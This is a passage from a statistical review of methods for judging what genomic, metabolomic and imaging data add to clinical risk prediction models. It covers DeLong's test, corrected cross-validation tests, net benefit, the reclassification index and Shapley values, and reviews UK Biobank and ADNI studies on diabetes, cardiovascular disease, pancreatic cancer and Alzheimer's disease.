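Jin and colleagues applied the method to data from 669 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative who had undergone two kinds of PET scan. Amyloid-PET shows deposits of the protein amyloid-beta, and FDG-PET shows how much glucose the brain uses. Each scan provided measurements for 160 brain regions.

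| Outcome | H for amyloid-PET (95% interval) | H for FDG-PET (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory score | 0.170 (0.109 to 0.233) | 0.147 (0.078 to 0.191) |
| Executive function score | 0.089 (0.048 to 0.139) | 0.230 (0.161 to 0.306) |
| Late mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease | 0.033 (0.011 to 0.066) | 0.168 (0.106 to 0.229) |

Both scans added information for every outcome. FDG-PET added more for executive function and diagnosis, where the intervals don't overlap, and the two scans were about equal for memory. Each number measures what one scan adds to the other, so H would be zero for both scans if they duplicated each other, like the two liver-fat tests described earlier. The models had no clinical variables, so the results don't measure what either scan would add to a memory clinic's ordinary records.

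The method is least reliable when H is small, which is when people most need it. In simulations with 300 patients and 600 variables, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should when H was fairly large, but less often when H was small. One likely reason is that the screening step picks variables using the same patients' outcomes, so some are selected by chance. I would want to see a small but significant H confirmed in new patients.

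### Why DeLong's test misses real gains

Clinical papers more often report a change in AUC, usually with a p-value from DeLong's test. The test divides the difference by a standard error that allows for both models having been tested on the same patients:

z = (AUC_full − AUC_baseline) / SE

Researchers often find that a marker is significant in the regression but the change in AUC is not. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) cites a prostate cancer study in which body mass index had p = 0.001 in the regression, but the AUC rose from 0.718 to 0.725, with p = 0.6.

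Vickers and colleagues simulated datasets of 500 patients, fitted regressions with and without a new marker, and compared the two AUCs on the same patients. When the marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test gave false positives about 5% of the time, as it should, while DeLong's test did so less than 0.6% of the time. Because DeLong's test was so conservative, it also missed more real gains. When a moderately informative marker was added to a moderately informative baseline, the likelihood-ratio test detected the gain in 60% of simulations and DeLong's test in 10%.

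DeLong's test is unreliable when it compares nested models on their own training data. If the added marker is useless, its fitted coefficient is close to zero and both models rank the patients almost identically. The AUC difference then clusters near zero instead of following the normal distribution that the z-score requires. The standard error is also wrong, because DeLong's formula treats both models as fixed even though their coefficients were estimated from the same patients.

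Vickers and colleagues concluded that AUC comparison has "vastly inferior statistical properties" and that researchers should test a marker once, in the regression. Chen and colleagues objected that the problem was misuse of DeLong's test, which is designed for fixed models and independent test patients, rather than the AUC itself. When they simulated fixed models, the false-positive rate was close to 5%.

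The likelihood-ratio test and DeLong's test have different null hypotheses. The likelihood-ratio test assesses whether the marker would improve prediction given unlimited training data. DeLong's test on new patients assesses whether the two trained models, with and without the marker, perform equally well, including any flaws they acquired from a limited sample. In a small study, the tests can differ and both be correct, because a scan can hold predictive information even when the model that uses it performs no better. DeLong's test is more relevant to a hospital about to install the model, and the likelihood-ratio test to a researcher deciding whether to collect more scans.

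The two groups agree that nobody should use DeLong's p-value on training data. A sensible approach is to run the likelihood-ratio test first, then report the AUC change with an interval to describe the size of the gain. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices*, a study of blood-count indices for detecting endometrial cancer, followed this order. No index was significant, so the intervals showed only how large a gain was still compatible with the data.

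Researchers can get a p-value for the AUC change itself from the permutation test proposed in *A Permutation Test Approach to Provide Exact Inference* (Saha-Chaudhuri, Cheung and Katki, 2020). In the paper's simulations of small and moderate samples, the test had about the same error rate and power as the likelihood-ratio test.

### Resampling a difference in AUC or C-index

With two finished models and a set of new patients, the simplest method is the paired bootstrap. The analyst draws a random sample of the test patients with replacement, equal in size to the original, and computes

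Δ = C_full − C_baseline

on that sample. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. The method works for the AUC, the C-index or any other measure, and for any kind of model.

The bootstrap must resample patients and keep both models' predictions for each one. As with shared folds, the difference between the models' scores then varies less than either score, so the models' intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. The bootstrap treats the models as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that comes from training them, and it can't make up for a test set with only seven events.

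Small studies usually can't spare a separate test set, so they rely on cross-validation. Many then run a paired t-test on the fold-by-fold differences as if the folds were independent measurements. They aren't independent, because their training sets overlap. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their patients.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies from high-impact journals that tested differences between models using cross-validation folds, and found that 204 (97%) ignored the dependence between folds. In 420 simulated scenarios where the models had equal true performance, the usual tests gave a significant difference about 19% of the time with one round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% of the time with 30 rounds.

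More repetition makes the problem worse because it adds numbers without adding patients. Any finite dataset favours one of the two models slightly, and a t-test that counts 300 folds as 300 independent observations will eventually declare that accident significant. Repetition is still useful for getting a stable estimate of the difference. The corrected resampled t-test changes the standard error to allow for the overlap:

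t = d̄ / √[s² × (1/J + n_test/n_train)]

Here d̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the J fold differences, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of patients in each test fold and training set. An ordinary t-test has only the 1/J term. For 30 rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, the correction makes the standard error almost six times larger, so an uncorrected t of 6 becomes about 1.

The correction assumes a particular correlation between folds, and in one set of Zeng and colleagues' simulations it still gave too many false positives in 44% of the ten-fold scenarios. They propose an alternative called SHARP, in which the analyst randomly splits the patients into two halves, cross-validates within each half, and repeats the process with new splits. The halves share no patients, so the difference between their results shows how much the result varies.

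SHARP had the best power of the tests compared and controlled false positives well, but it trains each model on at most half the data. That could be a serious drawback for multimodal work, because a network with a scan encoder usually needs more patients than a clinical regression, so halving the sample could favour the baseline. For a study with 100 patients, the corrected t-test is probably the better choice.

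Zeng and colleagues add that an invalid test doesn't make a finding false. A large difference would often still be statistically significant under a valid test.

### Log-loss on new patients

Log-loss, unlike the AUC, depends on the predicted risks themselves:

log-loss = −(1/n) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is a patient's predicted risk, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log-loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of patients, so lower is better. In the invented example, adding the metabolite score lowers it from 0.2450 to 0.2387, a gain of 0.0063, which is half of Ĥ. Predicting the average risk of 8% for every patient would give a log-loss of 0.279. The clinical variables reduce the log-loss from that baseline to 0.2450, and the metabolite score reduces it further by about a fifth as much.

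Those figures come from the patients used to fit the models. To measure added value, the analyst calculates both models' losses for each new patient and reports the average difference with its standard error. The models must be fixed and the patients independent, but the models need not be nested or use a particular kind of network.

Log-loss is a strictly proper measure, which means that, on average, only the true risks achieve the best value. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters, using ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. Recalibrating the model improved every strictly proper measure and left the AUC unchanged, but it worsened accuracy and the F1 score,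 which many machine-learning papers use to choose between models. A team that judged a fused model by accuracy could therefore choose the version with worse-calibrated risks.

The weakness of log-loss is its sensitivity to confident mistakes. If the fused model gives a risk of 0.01% to one patient who then falls ill, that patient alone adds 0.0092 to the average loss over 1,000 people, more than the whole gain from the metabolites. A poorly calibrated network can also have a higher log-loss than the baseline even though it ranks patients better. Recalibrating both models on a separate set of patients before the test shows whether the problem is calibration or a lack of information.

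### Retraining without the modality

Neither the likelihood-ratio test nor Jin and colleagues' method works for an arbitrary machine-learning model. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Inference on Algorithm-Agnostic Variable Importance*, define the importance of a whole group of features in a way that does:

ψ = V(best predictor using everything) − V(best predictor using everything except m)

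V can be any performance measure for which higher is better, such as the AUC or the log-loss with its sign reversed. In practice, the analyst trains a flexible algorithm on all the modalities, trains it again without m, and compares the two models' performance on held-out folds. The retrained model can use the remaining modalities to compensate for the missing one, so ψ measures how much m adds to the other modalities rather than how much the full model relies on m.

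The definition of ψ uses the best possible predictors, so the accuracy of an estimate depends on how closely the algorithm approximates them. The true ψ can't be negative, but an estimate can be, as when adding MRI lowered the C-index in the prostate cancer experiments. As with MultiSurv, a negative estimate suggests a fitting problem.

Testing whether ψ is zero raises the nested-model problem again, because the full and reduced predictors can be nearly identical, leaving almost no difference to measure. Williamson and colleagues avoid this by evaluating the two predictors on separate groups of patients. The errors in the two scores then no longer cancel, and the difference follows a normal distribution. Splitting the patients lowers the test's power, so it suits cohorts of thousands better than a trial of 95 patients.

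### Net benefit

None of these tests considers what a doctor would do with the prediction. Net benefit does, using a risk threshold t above which the doctor would act:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. Someone whose threshold for treatment is a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

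In the invented example, the baseline's net benefit is 0.060 − 0.240/9 = 0.0333, and adding the metabolite score raises it to 0.062 − 0.231/9 = 0.0363. This small gain of 0.003 is equivalent to three more true positives per 1,000 patients with no extra false positives. Two come from the additional cases found, and the nine avoided false positives are worth one more. The hospital would run about 333 metabolite panels for each additional net true positive.

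The p-value of 0.0004 applies to the information in the score, not to the net benefit. The net benefit here depends on a handful of patients crossing the threshold, and another 1,000 patients might easily show a gain of zero or six. It therefore needs its own bootstrap interval, calculated from patients who weren't used for fitting.

A model should also have a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero, and treating all 1,000 patients in the example would have a net benefit of −0.022, so both models do better. Even a model with an excellent AUC may beat these policies only narrowly. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX found 414 of the 434 cancers with 164 false positives, a net benefit of 0.443. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.428, because malignant tumours were so common in that group.

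Clinicians from several countries disagree about which risk thresholds are reasonable for ADNEX, with answers anywhere between 5% and 40%. Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit across such a range as a decision curve. They warn against choosing the threshold that gives the best statistics, because the threshold should reflect the harms of false positives and false negatives. Miscalibration near the threshold also lowers net benefit. The formula leaves out the cost and discomfort of the test, which matter more for a biopsy or an MRI than for an extra test added to an existing blood order.

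### A reclassification index of 0.945

In *Multi-task deep learning for risk stratification and shared molecular architecture*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on blood metabolites and proteins from UK Biobank to predict six heart and metabolic diseases. Only about a tenth of the 297,067 participants had both kinds of data, so they designed the network to ignore missing data. They tested it on participants from Scotland, Wales and Newcastle, who had been held out of training. For heart failure, adding the network's risk score to the clinical model gave a continuous net reclassification improvement (NRI) of 0.945. In the 4,289 test participants with both kinds of data and no earlier heart failure, the C-index rose from 0.767 to 0.829.

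The continuous NRI counts how many people's predicted risks moved in the right direction:

NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] + [P(down | no event) − P(up | no event)]

The continuous net reclassification improvement runs from −2 to 2, so 0.945 is not a percentage of patients. It would result, for example, if adding the modality raised predicted risk for about 74% of the people who developed heart failure and lowered it for about 74% of those who didn't. A rise from 1.0% to 1.1% counts as much as one from 1% to 30%, although only the larger one is likely to change treatment.

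The NRI can also be large when a new model adds no predictive information. In another invented example, 500 people have a true risk of 15% and 500 have a true risk of 5%, so 75 and 25 of them fall ill. The old model predicts exactly those risks, and the new one predicts 16% and 4%. Among people who fall ill, the predicted risk rises for 75% and falls for 25%, which contributes 0.50. Among the others, it falls for 475 and rises for 425, which contributes 0.06. The NRI is 0.56, yet the AUC and the net benefit at a 10% threshold haven't changed, and the new predictions are less accurate than the old.

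*A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (Hilden and Gerds, 2013) makes this objection in general form, showing that someone can appear to improve even the model that generated the data, as measured by the NRI, without measuring anything new. *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* (Pepe, Fang and colleagues, 2013) adds that miscalibration can't inflate the gain in AUC, net benefit or the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted risks) in this way. A later version of that paper reports that the NRI is likely to be positive for a useless marker even in a large, independent test set.

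*Net Reclassification Index* (Pepe and Janes, 2013) gives an example with 9,581 validation patients. Adding four markers to a baseline score lowered the AUC by 0.012, but the continuous NRI was 0.129, with p < 0.001. Refitting the model also raised the baseline score's weight from 2.03 to 2.09, which would spread the risks apart much as in the invented case.

A serious argument for the continuous NRI is that the AUC is hard to raise once the baseline model is good. Suppose a new marker is normally distributed, independent of the baseline, and on average half a standard deviation higher in people who fall ill. Adding it raises an AUC of 0.70 by about 0.036 but an AUC of 0.90 by only 0.008. The continuous NRI is about 0.39 in both cases, so it describes the marker's strength more consistently.

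Defenders of net reclassification improvement accept that it depends on calibration, as in the 2014 reply by Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues, *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models*. In separate guidance, *Net reclassification improvement*, Leening, Vedder and colleagues (2014) asked researchers to use clinically meaningful risk categories, report the figures for events and non-events separately, and follow a promising result with a decision analysis. In *Absolute vs additive net reclassification index*, Leening and Pencina (2018) pointed readers to measures that weigh the two kinds of error, including net benefit.

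This reply supports careful use of risk categories more than it supports the continuous index. Good calibration removes the false gains, but the continuous index still counts trivial changes in risk in full. A team with calibrated models and a meaningful threshold can also calculate net benefit directly. Van Calster and Steyerberg, who helped write the 2014 reply, now recommend the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the predicted risks as the essential set.

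Measures other than the NRI also support Cao and colleagues' heart failure result. The C-index rose by 0.062, more than any gain over a clinical baseline in the diabetes and cancer studies described so far, and the calibration plots looked good. But the NRI makes weaker gains look similar. For coronary heart disease it was 0.574, while the C-index rose by only 0.022. Cao and colleagues present the NRI as an assessment of clinical utility, although it doesn't include a treatment threshold or the consequences of errors. Their abstract more fairly calls the added value modest.

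The C-index also shows which modality was useful. For heart failure, adding proteins alone to the clinical model raised the C-index to 0.828, and adding metabolites as well raised it to 0.829. For type 2 diabetes, adding metabolites alone raised it from 0.775 to 0.824, but adding both raised it only to 0.805. The single-modality scores came from hiding the other modality from the trained network, so a network retrained on metabolites alone might do better or worse.

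NT-proBNP, which hospitals already measure to diagnose heart failure, had the strongest selection score of any protein in the network. The clinical baseline didn't include it, so one routine blood test might provide some of the 0.062 improvement without the other 2,922 proteins on the panel.

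## What genomic, metabolomic and imaging inputs have added in patient cohorts

Most large studies that add these modalities one at a time use UK Biobank, which holds genetic, blood and imaging data on the same volunteers and links the data to their later health records. The volunteers are healthier than the general population and mostly of European ancestry. Agreement between two UK Biobank studies is weaker confirmation than agreement between studies of separate cohorts, because UK Biobank studies share many participants and the same laboratory platforms.

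### Type 2 diabetes

Xie and colleagues fitted their diabetes models on 23,108 participants and tested them on another 19,732. In total, 1,090 people developed diabetes within ten years. The clinical baseline had a C-index of 0.862.

| Added to the clinical baseline | C-index | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Polygenic score | 0.870 | 0.008 |
| 11 metabolites | 0.868 | 0.006 |
| 15 proteins | 0.884 | 0.022 |
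| All three | 0.891 | 0.029 |

The gain from adding metabolites alone had a p-value of 0.008, which corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 0.002 to 0.010 for the gain. The gains from adding each of the other two data types alone had p-values below 0.001.

Adding the polygenic score and metabolites together to a model that already includes the proteins raises the C-index by only 0.007, half the sum of their separate gains (0.014). Some of the shortfall arises because the C-index's scale is compressed near 1. If the three modalities supplied entirely separate, normally distributed information, the polygenic score and metabolites would raise the C-index from 0.884 to about 0.895, a gain of 0.011. The scale therefore explains roughly 0.003 of the 0.007 shortfall. The other 0.004 presumably reflects information that the proteins had already supplied.

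Most of this overlap is probably between the metabolites and the proteins, which come from the same blood sample. Correlations between single metabolites and single proteins reached almost 0.5, while the polygenic score's correlation with any blood marker was at most 0.11. Overlap can be large even when pairwise correlations are weak, because 15 proteins together may predict a metabolite that none of them predicts well alone.

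Metabolites may still be relevant to diabetes despite the overlap. A clinic could expect the full 0.006 gain from adding them only if it doesn't already measure the proteins. Xie and colleagues conclude that the protein panel alone is the more practical choice.

The study left out imaging, and its baseline model included no routine blood tests beyond HbA1c. It compared the protein model with a separate model that added those tests to the baseline (0.875), so it doesn't show what the proteins would add to the routine tests. The polygenic score's developers also tuned it partly on UK Biobank data, so its gain may be slightly too high.

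The only earlier study to combine the same three modalities to predict diabetes used 1,105 people from the English EPIC-Norfolk cohort, 375 of whom developed the disease. Adding all three raised the C-index from 0.82 to 0.87 (p = 0.045), but adding any one alone did not raise it significantly.

### Cardiovascular disease

European guidelines recommend SCORE2, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and two cholesterol measurements. *Combined clinical, metabolomic, and polygenic scores for cardiovascular risk prediction* (Ritchie, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested additions to SCORE2 in 297,463 UK Biobank participants. At the start, none had cardiovascular disease or diabetes or took cholesterol-lowering drugs. Within ten years, 8,919 had a first cardiovascular event. SCORE2 alone had a C-index of 0.719.

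| Added to SCORE2 | Gain in C-index (95% interval) | Future cases moved to a higher risk category, net | Other people moved to a higher risk category, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygenic scores | 0.009 (0.008 to 0.011) | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| Metabolomic scores | 0.010 (0.009 to 0.012) | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| 11 clinical blood tests | 0.014 (0.012 to 0.015) | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.024 (0.022 to 0.027) | 16.7% | 3.1% |

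The separate gains sum to 0.033, but the joint gain is 0.024. The calculation used for diabetes predicts a joint gain of about 0.031 for three independent modalities, so most of the shortfall here comes from overlap and little from the scale. One source of overlap is albumin, which both the metabolomic platform and the clinical laboratory measured. It gave the largest gain of any single metabolomic marker (0.005).

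Ritchie and colleagues describe the components as largely independent because most of the associations weakened but stayed significant in the joint model. With 8,919 events, a marker could lose much of its effect and still be significant, so the joint gain is a better measure of independence. That gain is about three-quarters of what full independence would give, which roughly supports their description.

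The polygenic and metabolomic scores raised the C-index almost equally, but the metabolomic scores moved more people into a higher risk category, both future cases and people who stayed well. The polygenic scores moved up a net 390 future cases and 1,800 people who stayed well, or 4.6 people who stayed well per future case. The metabolomic scores moved up 790 future cases and 5,700 people who stayed well, a ratio of 7.3. Which scores are preferable depends on how much harm unnecessary treatment does.

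Adding only cystatin C, a routine blood marker of kidney function, raised the C-index by 0.006, more than half the gain from the metabolomic scores.

Ritchie and colleagues' study had no imaging, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the 0.024 would remain in patients who have had a coronary calcium scan. In an editorial, *Improving risk prediction via predicting coronary plaque volume*, Rikhi, Blaha and Blankstein (2026) describe the improvement from these scans as significant and that from genetic and metabolic scores as modest. Ritchie and colleagues' pooled estimates are probably also a little high, because they include the people whose data were used to set the models' weights, though results in the separate replication group were similar.

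### Pancreatic cancer

*Development of a predictive model for pancreatic cancer integrating serum metabolomics* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest view of how inputs overlap, reporting every combination of three additions to age and sex. The additions were eight clinical variables (including smoking, waist circumference, HbA1c and liver enzymes), a polygenic score of 22 variants, and a weighted score of 52 metabolites. The study followed 157,235 UK Biobank participants, 878 of whom developed pancreatic cancer, and tested the models on 30% of the participants.

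Age and sex alone reached a C-index of 0.722. The clinical variables raised it by 0.033 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.057). The gains from the other two modalities depended on what the model already contained:

| Already in the model | Gain from polygenic score | Gain from metabolite score |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Age, sex and the other score | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Age, sex and clinical variables | 0.013 | 0.001 |
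| Everything else | 0.013 | 0.001 |

The polygenic score adds nearly the same amount in every row. The metabolite score keeps its value when the polygenic score is in the model but loses almost all of it once the clinical variables are included, so it overlaps with waist size, blood sugar and liver enzymes rather than with genes. When the metabolite score was added last, the gain was 0.001 (0.000 to 0.005, p = 0.373). Because this interval excludes even a gain of 0.01, it is much stronger evidence that the score adds little than a non-significant result from a small study would be.

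Wang and colleagues suggest that the gain may also be small because some metabolites change in response to a hidden tumour, which would limit their value for long-term prediction. They cite a Japanese study in which several metabolites were associated only with cancers diagnosed within six years of the blood sample.

UK Biobank lacked family history of pancreatic cancer and the tumour marker CA19-9, so the baseline omitted both. Family history partly reflects inherited risk, so the polygenic score might add less to a baseline that included it.

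*Value of Multiomics Over Clinical Risk Factors in Hypertension Prediction*, a Finnish study of 2,573 people, 393 of whom developed high blood pressure, found a similar contrast between genes and metabolites. Adding a polygenic score to the clinical data raised the AUC from 0.725 to 0.735, while adding metabolites instead lowered it to 0.709. This fall suggests a fitting problem, as in the prostate cancer experiments with MRI.

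Metabolite and genetic data can add separate predictive information. In *Prediction of Episodic Memory With Multiomics Scores*, a metabolite score added 1.6 percentage points to the share of variation in memory that the model explained, a polygenic score added 5.6, and the two together added 7.8. The joint gain is slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains, but the test group had only 104 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

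### Seven kinds of data in a fixed order

Researchers often add modalities in one fixed order instead of testing every combination, of which there are 127 for seven modalities. Demircan, Carrasco-Zanini and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven prioritization of high-risk individuals for weight loss interventions*, used a fixed order to predict 18 possible complications of obesity over ten years in 197,264 UK Biobank participants with a body mass index of at least 27. At each step, they selected the 20 most useful features from the enlarged pool.

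| Data added, in order | Change in median C-index across outcomes |
|---|---|
| General health and behaviour | starting point |
| Diagnoses and medication, then clinical blood tests | +0.025 |
| Heart and lung measurements | −0.0006 |
| Body composition | +0.002 |
| Metabolites | −0.0003 |
| Polygenic scores | +0.003 |

The order in which inputs are added to a model determines which input is credited with the information they share. The clinical blood tests were added first and already contained much of the same information as the metabolites, so the metabolites improved prediction little. If the metabolites had been added first, the blood tests might have looked redundant instead. Shapley values, the subject of the next section, remove this dependence by averaging each input's contribution over all orders.

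The fixed order still makes sense for a health service because it runs roughly from information clinics already have to tests they would need to buy. The gain at each step therefore estimates what the next purchase would add. The same numbers would be misleading as a guide to which modality contains the most information.

The limit of 20 features also complicates the steps. A metabolite can enter the model only by replacing another feature, so each change in the C-index shows whether the new modality offers better candidates, and the C-index can fall slightly. The limit may not have mattered much, since most modalities on their own performed about the same with all their features as with 20.

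Polygenic scores were the weakest modality alone, with a median C-index of 0.564, compared with 0.695 for clinical blood tests. They were added last but gave the largest of the last four gains. Genetic data overlap little with the rest of the medical record, and when they are added last, this matters more than how well they predict alone.

Metabolites and polygenic scores improved prediction so little that Demircan and colleagues left them out of their final model, OBSCORE. OBSCORE uses the same 20 clinical features for every complication, and its C-index was typically within about 0.012 of the models that could draw on all seven modalities.

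### Scans

Abdominal MRI gave one of the larger gains over a good clinical baseline. In Peng and colleagues' test group, 171 of 11,049 people developed diabetes. Adding liver fat to the baseline raised predictive performance from 0.820 to 0.832, adding liver volume raised it to 0.842, and adding abdominal fat and pancreas volume raised it to 0.849. The total gain was 0.029 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.041). The two liver measurements accounted for 0.022 of this gain, though the split also depends on the order in which the measurements were added.

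The study had no genetic or metabolomic data, and its baseline omitted liver enzymes. Many patients have had these measured, and the results might supply some of the same information as the liver scan.

For Alzheimer's disease, the measured value of a scan depends heavily on whether the baseline model includes memory tests. *Standardized Comparison of Clinical, Cognitive, Genetic, Neuroimaging, and Fluid Biomarkers* (Choe, 2026) used data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would progress to Alzheimer's disease within 24 months. The study reports 2,430 participants, 547 of whom progressed. All seven models used the same algorithm and settings, with missing values replaced by the median.

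| Added to age and sex | AUC, all participants | AUC, people with complete data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.556 | |
| APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises Alzheimer's risk | 0.692 | |
| Spinal fluid proteins | 0.729 | 0.770 |
| PET scans | 0.783 | 0.863 |
| Structural MRI | 0.836 | |
| Cognitive tests | 0.918 | |
| All five | 0.933 | 0.943 |

MRI adds 0.280 to age and sex, an unrealistically weak baseline because a memory clinic will always test memory. APOE, spinal fluid, PET and MRI together add only about 0.016 to the cognitive tests (p < 0.001). Choe built no model with four of the five modalities, so we can't tell from the results which of the four additions provided that gain.

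Choe ranks MRI as the best biological modality, but the comparison with PET is unfair. Each PET measurement was missing for 38% to 53% of participants, compared with at most 16% for each MRI measurement, and missing values were replaced with medians, which carry no information about the individual patient. Among the 968 people with both kinds of PET measurement, the PET model scored 0.863, higher than the MRI model in the full group. Those people may differ from the rest, so this doesn't prove that PET is better, but it does make MRI's ranking uncertain.

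The cohort also has a serious problem. *Multimodal deep learning models for early detection of Alzheimer's disease stage* reports a total of just over 2,220 people in ADNI's first four studies, including healthy volunteers and people with dementia, so it is hard to see how 2,430 ADNI participants could have had mild impairment and a known diagnosis two years later. Those who progressed had an average score of 24.5 (standard deviation 2.7) on the MMSE, a 30-point cognitive test. ADNI normally required a score of at least 24 for its mild impairment group, so many of those who progressed may already have had dementia.

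If so, the cognitive tests were partly detecting existing disease, and the score of 0.918 is too high. Choe acknowledges that even a correctly selected cohort would involve some circularity, because doctors use cognitive tests to diagnose Alzheimer's disease.

Seletkov, Starck and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven preclinical disease risk assessment using imaging in UK biobank*, used whole-body MRI to predict who would be diagnosed with diseases from seven groups within three years of the scan. The other modality consisted of lifestyle, medical history and simple physical measurements. The models took the scans either as raw images or as radiomics features, which are numerical descriptions of each organ's size, shape and texture.

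Adding radiomics features raised average accuracy for six of the seven groups: pancreatic disease, liver disease, cancer, chronic lung disease, chronic kidney disease and osteoarthritis. The whole-body scan didn't help significantly for cardiovascular disease. Measurements from a dedicated heart MRI were more useful, probably because a low-resolution still image can't show how well the heart pumps. A finding that imaging adds nothing may therefore apply only to the type of scan tested.

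Those gains are weak evidence about screening. Seletkov and colleagues paired each future patient with a healthy person of similar age, sex, body mass index and ethnicity. Matching largely removes the predictive value of these variables, which weakens the non-imaging model. It also creates test groups in which half the people fall ill. Some of those groups were very small, with 78 people for chronic lung disease and 82 for liver disease.

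### Genomic, metabolomic and imaging data on the same people

A study that adds a polygenic score, a metabolite panel and a scan one at a time to a clinical baseline, in the same people, seems to be missing from the literature. Several projects come close:

- *mmid* (2026) combines heart MRI, electrocardiograms and polygenic scores from UK Biobank to predict heart disease, but not metabolites.
- *An open-source framework for end-to-end analysis of electronic health record data* combines clinical risk factors, metabolites and retinal scans to predict heart attacks, but not genetic data.
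- *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) predicts ten-year mortality from 23 modalities in UK Biobank, including polygenic scores and metabolites, but not MRI.
- *Artificial intelligence-driven multi-omics approaches in Alzheimer's disease*, a review, lists a database that contains MRI, genetic and metabolomic data. Some participants lack some of the modalities, and the project built no prediction model.

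Part of the explanation is that UK Biobank took blood from its participants at recruitment, between 2006 and 2010, but began MRI only in 2014, for about a fifth of them. Follow-up after the scan is short, so few people have fallen ill. Peng and colleagues had 36,833 participants with scans but only 570 cases of diabetes.

A lack of metabolite data should no longer prevent a three-way comparison, since Ritchie and colleagues had these data for almost 300,000 people. Most of Peng and colleagues' participants probably have genomic, metabolomic and imaging data, so someone could run the comparison for diabetes now. The comparison would favour the scan, because the metabolites would come from blood taken at least four years before it.

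The comparison would also be likely to miss small gains. Xie and colleagues' test group had about 500 cases of diabetes, and adding metabolites produced a gain of 0.006 (p = 0.008). With 171 cases, as in Peng and colleagues' test group, the same gain would have a p-value of about 0.12.

### How the baseline, the patients and the outcome change the gain

The same test tends to add less when the baseline model is stronger. In earlier UK Biobank work by Xie and colleagues' group, the same 11 metabolites raised the C-index of the clinical diabetes model from 0.815 to 0.834. That gain of 0.019 is about three times the 0.006 that Xie and colleagues found over the baseline of 0.862, although the participants also differed. Of the 277 individual blood markers that Ritchie and colleagues tested, 66 significantly improved SCORE2, but only 16 improved QRISK3, a British score that uses more of the patient's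 medical history.

Polygenic scores and metabolites mostly add around 0.01 over strong baselines, and researchers disagree about whether that is worth having. Xie and colleagues point out that adding HDL cholesterol to a standard heart risk score raises the C-index by about 0.01, which many researchers consider clinically meaningful. But HDL cholesterol is cheap to test, so a gain that justifies measuring it might not justify a more expensive panel.

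Ritchie and colleagues make a stronger case by modelling what would happen if the UK screened everyone eligible, assuming that statins prevent one in five cardiovascular events. Per 100,000 people screened, using SCORE2 alone would prevent 208 events, and adding all three sets of tests would raise this to 376. About 22 people would still need to take statins for each event prevented, so the extra benefit involves treating roughly 3,700 more people. Some of that benefit would also come from lowering SCORE2's treatment threshold, which requires no extra laboratory tests.

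An average can also hide large differences between outcomes. In Demircan and colleagues' study, body composition raised the median C-index by only 0.002 but raised the C-index for sleep apnoea by 0.027. In Cao and colleagues' network, the most useful modality differed between heart failure and diabetes.

The gain from adding data also depends on which patients are studied. Adding proteins raised Xie and colleagues' C-index by 0.022 overall, but by 0.041 among people with prediabetes. HbA1c varies less in that group, so the clinical baseline ranks people less well (0.761) and leaves more room for improvement. No addition helped among people with a body mass index below 25. In Peng and colleagues' study, however, adding MRI raised the C-index by 0.043 in the same BMI range. Scans may reveal fat around the organs that weight doesn't, but few lean people developed diabetes, so the difference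 between the two studies could be due to chance.

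## Dividing predictive performance among modalities with Shapley values

When two modalities overlap, the one added to a model first gets the credit for the information they share, as with the blood tests and metabolites in Demircan and colleagues' obesity study. The invented example below gives the test-set AUC for every combination of a polygenic score, a metabolite panel and a scan, with a new model trained for each.

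| Invented example: modalities in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Genomic | 0.60 |
| Metabolomic | 0.66 |
| Imaging | 0.70 |
| Genomic + metabolomic | 0.70 |
| Genomic + imaging | 0.76 |
| Metabolomic + imaging | 0.72 |
| All three | 0.77 |

The metabolite panel raises the AUC by 0.16 when added first, by 0.10 after the polygenic score, by 0.02 after the scan, and by 0.01 after both. All four numbers correctly measure its added value, each for a different starting set of predictors.

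### Averaging over every order

Three modalities can join a model in six orders. The Shapley value of a modality is its average gain over all of them.

| Order | Genomic gain | Metabolomic gain | Imaging gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic, metabolomic, imaging | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Genomic, imaging, metabolomic | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Metabolomic, genomic, imaging | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Metabolomic, imaging, genomic | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
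| Imaging, genomic, metabolomic | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Imaging, metabolomic, genomic | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.067 | 0.077 | 0.127 |

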